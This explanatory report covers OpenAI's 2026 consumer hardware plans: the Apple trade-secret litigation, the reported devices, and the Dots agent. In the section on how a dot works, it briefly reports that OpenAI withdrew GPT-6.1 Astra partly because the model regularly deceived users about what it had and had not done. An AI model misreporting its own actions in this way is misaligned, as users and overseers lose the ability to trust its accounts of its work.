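Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request for early discovery on 13 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). He ordered the defendants to hand over forensic images (exact copies of devices) that they had already collected, the guides and scripts for interviewing Apple candidates, and Liu's conversations with Peng on the messaging app LINE since 1 January. They had 14 days, or five for material they had already gathered for the case. Apple could also question Liu, Tan, Peng and a company representative under oath.

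According to the order, Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu had used one of Apple's trade-secret files in March 2026, when he was already at OpenAI. OpenAI's expert found no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform, which leaves open whether he used one in another way. Apple also said that in June Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored", which can mean wiping them. The defendants said Apple did not claim that either of them had deleted or restored anything.

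Davila did not decide which expert was right, but he called Apple's concern about losing logs and similar data "well-taken". He refused Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and battery functions in consumer hardware, saying it belonged in ordinary discovery. He also put off every request that relied on the term "Apple Originated Information" because its definition was too vague. OpenAI had complained that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files, and Davila found that complaint "not entirely frivolous".

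### The "highly likely" injunction and OpenAI's promise

At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's information. He was more doubtful about Apple's proposal to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets, which Claims Journal reported he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer John Desmarais replied that the inspections would cover only a few people.

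After the judge's remark, OpenAI volunteered not to use the disputed material while the case continued, as Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. It also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

OpenAI's promise not to use Apple's trade secrets isn't an admission that it has them, although AppleInsider wrote in the headline of *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) that OpenAI "seemingly admits it has" them. If OpenAI's denials are true, the promise restricted it very little. But OpenAI had called an injunction "completely unnecessary" in August, and it made the promise only when it was about to lose.

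The promise and the injunction Apple asked for restrict what OpenAI can do with information. Neither would stop it from designing a device, hiring from Apple, or showing and selling a product that did not use the secrets. OpenAI would have to change any part of the product that depended on them. For example, if a supplier had used Apple's technique to finish the speaker's reported metal body, OpenAI would have to find and test another finish, which could take months.

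Such a promise is also hard to police, because engineers cannot forget what they learned at Apple, and it may be unclear whether an idea came from a secret document or from ordinary experience. Device images can show whether someone opened or copied a file, but they are less useful for tracing an idea someone remembered.

In July, Bloomberg Intelligence expected Apple to win early relief that would isolate the disputed material and require OpenAI to preserve evidence and certify its compliance, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's October promises came close to those terms, apart from the certification. A final judgment could go further and order OpenAI to redesign a product if Apple proved that it used Apple's trade secrets.

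Later in October, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruiting and about employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026) reports that he also scheduled the trial for July 2027.

### OpenAI's accusations against Apple

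Hours before the 14 October hearing, OpenAI made an accusation similar to Apple's against Liu. It said a former employee, who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned to Apple, had sent more than a hundred highly confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. OpenAI asked for time to investigate whether Apple had the information.

On 27 November OpenAI filed the accusation as a counterclaim, one of 12 in an 81-page filing, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (2026). Gizchina's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Trade Secrets* (2026) adds that the employee had spent six months at OpenAI. Besides the trade-secret claim, OpenAI alleges that Apple interfered with its contracts and broke California's competition rules.

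The more important claims for the device are about suppliers. *OpenAI countersues Apple, accusing it of pressuring suppliers* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the filing. OpenAI says Apple makes suppliers name their OpenAI projects and any former Apple staff working on them, then tries to keep people who have worked on OpenAI products off Apple jobs. One supplier reportedly moved its OpenAI work to the night shift to avoid overlapping with Apple's, which raised OpenAI's costs, and others reportedly moved meetings to hide them from Apple. Gizchina reports the stronger allegation that Apple pressured at least one supplier into halting OpenAI work.

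Apple might have an innocent reason for some of this. It believes OpenAI got a shared supplier to copy one of Apple's techniques, so it would naturally want to know who was working for both companies. Keeping the two groups of workers apart could protect its secrets. Pressing a supplier to stop OpenAI work altogether would be much harder to justify as protecting secrets, and the supplier's records could show whether Apple did so.

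OpenAI also attacks Apple's employment contracts, which it says treat nearly everything workers learn as secret and bar them from hiring away Apple staff for a year. According to Pritchard, it also accuses Apple of reading a former engineer's iMessages. The engineer is probably Liu. According to the messages OpenAI published in August, he had left his iCloud account signed in on a laptop at Apple and warned a colleague that material from his new company might appear there. The colleague promised not to look at anything else.

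Apple called the countersuit "a transparent attempt to distract" from its own case. It denied using the returning employee to get OpenAI's secrets or trying to shut OpenAI out of manufacturing. It has said since October that a check of its systems found no confidential OpenAI material. That check may be accurate, but it is weak evidence, as is OpenAI's internal investigation of its speaker.

### What the filings reveal about the device

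The two companies have exchanged hundreds of pages of accusations, but no filing that the press has described gives the device's name, shape, price or launch date.

The most informative passage about the design is OpenAI's description of the files it says it lost, which included images of unreleased hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information about at least one device. OpenAI therefore had images of a device and was able to plan its manufacture by the time the employee left. This fits the summer reports of a settled design, but it does not confirm that the device is a speaker.

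The October order mentions that OpenAI's Consumer Hardware Products Group includes a robotics group, which shows that the consumer team's work isn't limited to one speaker. This doesn't mean that the first device is a robot, and OpenAI's January request to American manufacturers had already covered robotics.

Apple's requests are weaker evidence of what OpenAI is making, because they reflect what Apple suspects. The subjects it wanted to search (metal finishes, power management and batteries) would suit the portable metal speaker that Bloomberg described, but also a phone, earbuds or almost any other portable device.

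The filings establish that Apple and OpenAI share some suppliers, but press accounts of the filings name none and do not show whether Foxconn or Luxshare will assemble the device. The night-shift story suggests that at least one supplier was doing regular work for OpenAI, although it could have been making parts or prototypes rather than finished products.

There is almost nothing about the schedule. The closest thing in OpenAI's published messages is a 31 January remark, apparently by Liu, that work at his "startup style company" would be "very hard in a couple months". This might refer to a development deadline, but it could just as easily be small talk.

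Redactions hide some of the missing detail. In the messages, OpenAI blacked out other people's names, Apple's project information and a schematic, so those redactions mostly cover Apple's products, not OpenAI's. Several people's names and addresses are also redacted from the lawyers' emails. Davila's order conceals the name of one person whose role Apple may ask about, and there is no good basis for guessing who it is.

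### Whether the lawsuit delayed the device

The lawsuit did not cause the move to 2027, because Welinder had sworn to the February 2027 limit five months before Apple sued. On 6 August, nearly four weeks after the complaint, Bloomberg was still reporting a 2027 release.

The case could still have slowed the work. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman argued in July that it would bring legal reviews, tighter internal controls and hours of depositions that took engineers away from their work. Former Apple employees might become reluctant to discuss their old jobs, and managers might avoid whole lines of questioning when recruiting. The Next Web wrote in its headline that the suit was "already hurting" OpenAI, but the suit was only days old and much of this was still a prediction. The same article reported that OpenAI had hired Apple's smart-glasses chief as recently as June, while Apple was already investigating.

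The November filing is better evidence of actual trouble because it describes specific changes at suppliers. OpenAI was seeking to prove that Apple had harmed it, so it had reason to make the problem sound serious. Even so, Constantin's account mentions higher costs and awkward scheduling but no missed launch date. Some of the pressure may also be unrelated to the lawsuit, since OpenAI describes that pressure as Apple's response to a new competitor.

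A delay within 2027 is more plausible. OpenAI could lose several months to legal checks or a supplier's withdrawal without contradicting Welinder. Outsiders would have trouble telling such a delay from one caused by ordinary hardware or software problems.

The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027, less than five months after the earliest shipping date. OpenAI may therefore have to decide whether to start selling the device before a jury has heard Apple's claims. If it does and then loses, redesigning a product already in shops would be far more expensive than changing a prototype. Apple's earlier trade-secret suit against the chip startup Rivos ended in a settlement, as did Waymo's against Uber over self-driving cars, so this case may never reach a verdict.

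## The phone and other devices reported for later

OpenAI has confirmed that it plans to make more than one device, but it has not said what any of them will be. In July 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Joanna Stern that the company was working on a "family of devices" and that its hardware was "coming soon". He would not describe the products or give a date, according to *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026). Altman had also used the phrase "family of devices" on the staff call in May 2025.

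OpenAI's job adverts give slightly more detail. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in November that they mention a new generation of AI consumer devices and cover operating systems, cameras and manufacturing. A phone would need all of these, but so would the speaker. Everything more specific about the later products comes from an analyst, unnamed sources or anonymous leaks.

### Kuo's two phone forecasts

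On 27 April 2026 Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, wrote on X that OpenAI was developing smartphone processors with the chipmakers MediaTek and Qualcomm. He said Luxshare would be the "exclusive system co-design and manufacturing partner" and mass production would begin in 2028, according to 9to5Mac. Kuo expected OpenAI to settle the specifications and suppliers by late 2026 or early 2027. He based these details on his own supply-chain research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly developing its own smartphone chips with MediaTek and Qualcomm*.

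Eight days later, in a new note, Kuo moved up his forecast for mass production to as early as the first half of 2027 and named MediaTek as the likely sole supplier of the processor, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Fast-Tracking AI Phone for 2027 Launch, Says Kuo* (2026). Qualcomm's shares had jumped as much as 13 percent after the first note, Roytburg reported.

The sales projections changed even more. According to Roytburg, the April note projected shipments of 300 to 400 million phones a year. In May, Kuo wrote that shipments could reach about 30 million in 2027 and 2028 combined if development stayed on track. That averages 15 million a year, one-twentieth of the low end of the April range. The April figure may have been the size of the market Kuo had in mind, since it makes little sense as a forecast for a company that has never sold a phone.

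These revisions are a reason to distrust the details, though not necessarily the whole story. A company choosing a chip often talks to rival suppliers, and an analyst who checks with those suppliers may hear about both sets of talks. The suppliers are less likely to know why OpenAI is in a hurry. Kuo said a phone would help OpenAI go public and that competition in AI phones was growing. That explanation is plausible but probably his own inference.

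Song reported in *OpenAI may explore smartphone development as it moves into hardware* that OpenAI and its potential partners did not confirm the plan. Around the time of the first note, Altman posted on X that it was a good moment to "seriously rethink how operating systems and user interfaces are designed". MacRumors' *OpenAI Reportedly Working on an AI Smartphone to Rival iPhone* (2026) quoted the post alongside Kuo's report, and 9to5Mac thought the timing was probably no coincidence. But the quoted line does not mention a phone, and Altman could have meant software for any kind of computer.

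### How an agent phone would work

Kuo calls the product an "AI agent phone". Its owner would state a goal and the software would carry out the steps, which people now do themselves by opening one app after another. If the owner's train was late, for example, the phone could work out the new arrival time, move a restaurant booking and tell the friend who was waiting.

To do that, the agent would need the owner's location, calendar and messages, and permission to act in several services at once. Apple and Google limit this on their phones, so Kuo argues that OpenAI can offer a complete agent only if it controls both the operating system and the hardware. According to 王's summary, Kuo's other two reasons are that a phone constantly detects what its owner is doing and that smartphones will remain among the best-selling personal devices for the foreseeable future.

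The reported parts fit this purpose. The main processor would be a customised version of MediaTek's Dimensity 9600, made with 2nm technology. Kuo calls the image signal processor, which turns raw camera data into a picture, the "headline spec". An improved version would keep more detail in very bright and very dark areas, so the AI could make sense of what was in front of the phone. Two separate AI processors would let the phone handle vision and language at the same time.

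The operating system is a harder problem, and none of the reports identify it. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*, considered a customised version of Android the natural starting point because it already has apps. A new system would give OpenAI more freedom, but developers would have to write software for it and customers would have to give up what they already use. With Android, OpenAI would probably still need an agreement with Google, a rival, to include Google's app store.

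Richard Ho, an OpenAI hardware executive, made a similar criticism of existing phones in a talk at Stanford. He said they were not designed for agents, because people open an app, do one thing and close it, according to GeekPark's *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* (2026). GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet, used his remark to explain the speaker, which has no apps to open, but it had headlined an earlier article about the talk with the idea that the smartphone is still hardware's "end point". His criticism is a good argument for either a speaker or a phone, so it is not evidence that OpenAI is making a phone.

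Commenters on Apple news sites were mostly scornful of the phone. One wrote under 9to5Mac's article, "The phone graveyard is littered with CEO egos," and 22 people liked the comment. A MacRumors reader imagined the phone refusing to change a privacy setting, and another thought the planned share sale was the only reason for the project.

### Foxconn's reported order

On November 18, National Business Daily reported that Luxshare was working with OpenAI on several products but had not taken on assembly of the phone, perhaps because of how it was allocating its resources. The next day Securities Times, another Chinese newspaper, reported that the order had gone to FIH Mobile, a subsidiary of Foxconn.

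王 (2026) of the news service Cailian Press added a launch date of late 2027 or 2028 in *OpenAI将进军手机市场 产品最快2027年有望上市*. The story also named three existing Apple suppliers, Luxshare, Lingyi iTech and AAC Technologies, as involved in parts and other work. Foxconn had not replied to Cailian Press when the story came out, and Keverenge wrote that neither OpenAI nor Foxconn had confirmed the order.

Securities Times and Cailian Press describe the order in almost identical Chinese wording. They may have had the same source, or one may have copied the other, so together they are little better evidence than a single report. Both wrote that FIH would "take part in" assembling the phone, which does not rule out a second assembler. Securities Times had not learned the order's size, the product plan or the production schedule.

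The November stories contradict Kuo's claim that Luxshare was the exclusive manufacturing partner, but they are consistent with his April timetable, in which OpenAI would finish choosing suppliers in late 2026 or early 2027. They also make it more likely that the phone project exists, because the reporters had their own supply-chain sources, though these may overlap with Kuo's.

It is less clear whether the phone has been delayed. Kuo wrote in May that it would be in mass production by the end of June 2027 if OpenAI met its target. Phones usually go on sale within a few months of that, so a launch in late 2027 would suggest a modest delay, while a launch in 2028 would undo the acceleration he had reported. However, Cailian Press did not describe its date as a delay, and its source may never have shared Kuo's view of the schedule.

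### The phone and the 2025 leak

Altman told his staff in May 2025 that the device would not be a phone or glasses. He meant only the first product in a wider family, so a later phone would not contradict him.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's first hardware play might be a phone* interpreted Kuo's May forecast to mean that the phone might come first. The dates overlapped, since the phone could enter production in the first half of 2027 and OpenAI had ruled out shipping its first device before the end of February. But The Information had already identified that device as a speaker, and Bloomberg later did the same. Kuo's forecast was about a different product, so it was not a good reason to think they were wrong.

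Altman's known remarks ruled out a phone only as OpenAI's first device, so MacRumors went a little too far in calling the phone a "notable reversal" of the company's publicly stated strategy. The press, however, had consistently reported that OpenAI was not working on a phone at all, according to 9to5Mac.

An OpenAI phone would still conflict somewhat with Altman and Ive's stated wish for a calmer device without a screen, since it would presumably have one. It would also compete with the product that the companion device was supposed to accompany. MacRumors wondered in May where the phone left Ive's project. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may want the speaker for the home and a phone for everywhere else.

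Bloomberg's July report best supports the second explanation. According to 9to5Mac, Bloomberg's sources described about five products in development and longer-term plans for a mobile device "capable of replacing the smartphone". Those sources were familiar with OpenAI's plans, while Kuo relies on the supply chain, so two different kinds of source point to a mobile product. However, Kuo describes a phone, and a device that replaces the smartphone may not be one. Forlini and Herrera had their own source for the work on a broader family of devices but cited only Kuo for the phone.

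### The lamp and the glasses

The Information's February story about the speaker also covered a smart lamp and smart glasses. Neither would be ready before 2028, according to MacRumors, and OpenAI could still cancel them because everything except the speaker was at an early stage. MacRumors did not name a chip supplier or manufacturer for either product. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the story.

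The Information's story is probably a fair account of OpenAI's plans in February, since it had sources who knew about them and did not oversell the products. It is weak evidence that either product will go on sale, because companies explore many devices they never sell, and Ive had spoken of 15 to 20 ideas only a few months earlier.

The evidence for the glasses is slightly stronger than the evidence for the lamp. OpenAI has hired Paul Meade, who led Apple's Vision Products Group, according to MacRumors' summer overview, *OpenAI's First Devices*. His experience would be useful for glasses, though he could be working on something else.

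In November, 雷科技 repeated the February report that the glasses would probably not enter mass production before 2028. It mentioned the lamp only in a list of past rumours. No newer date or cancellation appears to have been reported for either product.

### Earbuds and other wearables

Earbuds went from first to last in the reported order of OpenAI's devices within about six months. Soon after Lehane's January interview, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s first AI gadgets could be coming soon* stated as fact that OpenAI was developing them, with a likely release at the end of 2026. By the summer, MacRumors listed them only as a possibility, behind the speaker and the phone.

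The Sweetpea leak was far more specific than the early reports of a speaker, but later accounts of the first device matched the speaker reports. OpenAI released no earbuds in September.

The leak may still have described a real prototype, but readers who trusted it for its detail were misled about the first device. Reports of the phone's processor, memory and camera call for the same caution, however detailed they are. Kuo deserves more trust than an anonymous tipster because he publishes under his own name and has a reputation to lose, but his precise claims about suppliers and volume have not held up well either.

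Bloomberg reported in July that OpenAI had also "explored" wearables, including a pendant, and had shown interest in home robots. Exploring a pendant could mean little more than making a few models. The 9to5Mac account gives no date or supplier for either idea, and OpenAI declined to comment on Bloomberg's story. Forlini and Herrera described an AI pin and AI glasses as rumours.

### Which device comes next

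MacRumors put the speaker first, in early 2027, followed by the phone and then the glasses, the lamp and possibly the earbuds. The speaker's place is the most certain, since The Information and Bloomberg agree on it. The phone's place is less certain, but the November reports put it further behind the speaker, towards the end of 2027 or later. The order of the remaining products is close to guesswork.

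Luxshare's chief operating officer, Li Bin, told investors in August that customised products for an overseas AI-model company were progressing very efficiently and would make a clear contribution to results in 2027. 雷科技 took the unnamed customer to be OpenAI. If so, this is unusually good evidence that a device is close to production, because a listed company made the statement on the record, though the statement does not identify the device.

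National Business Daily reported from the supply chain on 19 November that OpenAI's first device might begin shipping at the end of 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later date Welinder gave under oath, because suppliers also use "shipping" for goods that leave the factory. Luxshare could send finished devices to OpenAI in December, and OpenAI could hold them for two months or more before the first customer got one.

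## What OpenAI said and showed from September to early December 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have unveiled the companion device by 8 December 2026. There is no sign in the press of an event, an official picture, a product name or a waiting list. Articles from that week still relied on Mark Gurman of Bloomberg for the device's shape. One of them, *Il dispositivo OpenAI con i ChatGPT dot, come Meta Muse Charm*, published by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico on 7 December, said the design in its lead picture was pure fantasy, which suggests that OpenAI had not released a real picture.

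OpenAI unveiled software that autumn, an AI agent named Dots. On 6 December Gurman reported that the company's first device would centre on Dots.

### Bloomberg's July timetable

Apple sued OpenAI on Friday 10 July. By the following Monday, Bloomberg was reporting that OpenAI still planned to unveil its first product in 2026 and release it in 2027 (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*). Three days was hardly enough time for the lawsuit to change the plan, so the report mostly shows what OpenAI intended before Apple sued.

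The next day, Bloomberg described the speaker and gave the same two dates. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, added that the timeline could change. Gurman repeated the dates in August. All of this came from unnamed people, so the timetable was Bloomberg's account of a plan, not a promise by the company. Under that timetable, OpenAI had until 31 December to show the device.

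### DevDay on 29 September

DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco, was an obvious place to unveil the device, since Altman and Ive had appeared there together the year before. This time Altman unveiled Dots, an AI personal agent. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among the jobs OpenAI had in mind for it.

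Altman told reporters that day to expect "a mass-market [product] for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a story by the technology newsletter Platformer. He was referring to a wider release of Dots, not to hardware. Only paying ChatGPT users could get Dots at first.

OpenAI showed Dots and began rolling it out the same day, first to users on the Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans in certain countries. It could do this because Dots is software, which needs no factory or stock and can be released gradually.

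### How a dot works

OpenAI calls the agents "dots" and one person's agent "a dot". OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only responds to messages, a dot keeps working towards its owner's goals after the conversation ends, and can suggest the next step or carry it out.

Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it works even when its owner's laptop is off. It runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). It appears on screen as a colourful, fuzzy character that the owner can name.

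People can reach their dot through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Microsoft Teams. They can also talk something through with it on a voice call, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement. The dot learns from feedback and is supposed to pick up its owner's preferences and the standard of work they want over time.

On 2 December, OpenAI gave a household example in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Without being asked, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. To do this, the dot would need to know about the purchase, presumably from an email or a shopping account, and keep checking the price.

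Casey Newton of Platformer tried Dots before writing about the launch. His dot, a blue cloud named Kicker, turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy. It also helped with paperwork for an insurance broker, for which it tracked down the lease and looked through budget files and city websites. Newton found Dots highly capable and intuitive. His testing was limited, though, and a few successful errands are weak evidence of how often a dot would make a serious mistake over several months.

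Mistakes are a serious concern because a dot may have access to someone's messages, email and money. The day before DevDay, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Altman and other executives told users that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered much better aligned, meaning it more reliably does what people intend. Dots also asks for approval before taking sensitive actions.

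On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and made Dots available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI had stressed office work at the September launch, but in the December announcement it put everyday tasks first, such as hunting for a flat or catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill.

### The October court filing

Most of OpenAI's known statements about its hardware that autumn came from the lawsuit with Apple. OpenAI came closest to showing a product on 14 October, when it accused a former employee of taking files that included detailed images of an unreleased product (MacRumors, *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Showed Its Device Plans to Apple*, 2026).

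The filing was OpenAI's own statement, but it did not unveil the device, because the public saw none of the images. If the accusation is true, some people at Apple had by then seen more of OpenAI's plans than any potential customer.

The next day Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, said of OpenAI's hardware plans, "We don't feel threatened" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple SVP Greg Joswiak*). The remark is weak evidence of Apple's real opinion, because a marketing chief would be unlikely to admit to feeling threatened, least of all by a company that Apple was suing. We also can't learn anything about the device from it, since there is no evidence that Joswiak had seen it.

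### Gurman's report of 6 December

Gurman's report soon spread to other countries. On 8 December the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised it in *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026), writing that OpenAI would release its first AI hardware in 2027, centred on Dots and similar in concept to Meta's Muse Charm. A day earlier, the Turkish site Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın geliştirdiği yeni cihaz, yapay zeka ajanı Dots'u merkeze alabilir* (2026) had presented the connection with Dots as a claim. Punto Informatico wrote that it was still hypothetical. All three articles probably go back to Gurman, so they count as one sourced report.

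Gurman had already described the doughnut shape, the hockey-puck size and the moving parts in his August article. The role of Dots and the comparison with Meta were new.

Muse Charm is a $299 gadget for talking to Muse, Meta's AI agent. According to Horne (2026), in *Meta says Muse could expand to watches and a phone-like device*, it has a roughly two-inch screen and saves its owner from taking out a phone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented it on stage in September, and Meta began selling it in some countries at the start of December.

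The comparison raises the question of whether OpenAI's device might have a screen after all. Punto Informatico did not rule one out, and IT之家 mentioned animated effects, which could equally mean a display or lights. Neither attributed a screen to Gurman, whose sources had described a speaker without one in the summer. He probably meant that both products give one company's agent its own physical device.

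OpenAI itself does not appear to have linked Dots to any hardware. In September it listed ways to reach a dot, all of which work on devices people already own. Its December examples from home life would work as well on a phone as on a kitchen speaker.

Even so, Gurman's claim is plausible because Dots already does much of what the reported speaker would need to do. In February The Information described a speaker that would notice an early meeting and suggest going to bed. Dots can connect to email and calendars, offer help unprompted and talk aloud. Because a dot runs on a computer in the cloud, a small battery-powered speaker could leave most of the work to it. The speaker would add a camera and a microphone that is always within earshot.

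IT之家 described Dots as essentially a personality for Computer Use, the ChatGPT feature that operates a computer on someone's behalf. That fairly describes the fuzzy characters but leaves out the continuous work that would make Dots useful in a speaker. IT之家 also reported that a dot can shop for its owner if the owner lets a service called ChatGPT Wallet manage their money. The Information's February story also mentioned purchases, made by face recognition, but nobody has reported a connection between the two.

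Some parts of Dots would be awkward without a screen. An owner can approve a $300 refund request by voice, but it would be tedious to listen to a lawyer's email or an insurance form before approving it. For jobs like Newton's, people would probably give the speaker an instruction and check the result on a phone or computer.

Dots would also affect the speaker's cost, because in early December OpenAI was still offering it only on paid plans. If that is still true when the speaker goes on sale, buyers may need a subscription on top of the $300 to $400 that OpenAI had reportedly discussed. Muse is free, and Meta plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions. OpenAI could avoid requiring a separate subscription by including Dots in the speaker's price or by releasing the mass-market version Altman mentioned.

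Gurman's date is hard to interpret, partly because the verb IT之家 used for what OpenAI will do in 2027, 推出, can mean either introducing a product or releasing it. Webrazzi and Punto Informatico wrote about the device reaching the market, which agrees with Bloomberg's July timetable. But neither IT之家 nor Punto Informatico mentioned the 2026 unveiling, which was also in that timetable. OpenAI may have postponed the unveiling, or the two sites may have focused on when people could buy the device.

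### Reasons for the timing

OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it had not shown the device by early December, or why customers would have to wait until 2027. The published extracts of Welinder's February declaration give an earliest shipping date but no reason for it. Altman said in 2025 that hardware is hard, but that is true of almost any new device.

In its November countersuit, OpenAI came closest to naming a cause for any delay, but as far as press accounts show, it blamed Apple's pressure on suppliers for raising costs, not for delaying the device.

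In May 2025, Altman told employees he feared competitors would copy the device. With sales ruled out until at least March 2027, a demonstration in September would have given Amazon, Google and Meta about five months to respond. This may explain why OpenAI did not show the device at DevDay, but Altman has not publicly connected the two.

Commentators have suggested other causes. Velasco mentioned the memory-chip shortage, and Gurman expected Apple's lawsuit to take up engineers' time. OpenAI has not confirmed either as a reason for its schedule.

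If Gurman is right about Dots, the software may also have been a factor. OpenAI would have had good reason to test the agent with ordinary subscribers before putting it in a speaker with a camera, and it opened Dots to Plus users worldwide only on 2 December. However, about seven months before it unveiled Dots, OpenAI had already ruled out shipping the device before March 2027, so the state of the agent in the autumn cannot explain the original date.

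Punto Informatico focused more on the competition than on the causes of the delay. It argued that Meta's early start had forced OpenAI to chase a rival, which is unusual for a company used to setting trends. Meta did reach the shops first, but that does not mean OpenAI copied the idea. The Information and Bloomberg had described OpenAI's speaker months before Zuckerberg presented Muse Charm.

The site also doubted that such gadgets would sell, given the failure of Humane's AI Pin and the Rabbit R1. It suggested those two devices may have come at the wrong time, or that their makers were wrong to think people would give up their phones for them. Muse Charm's first months on sale will be a useful test of this, and OpenAI will see some of the results before it has to ship anything.
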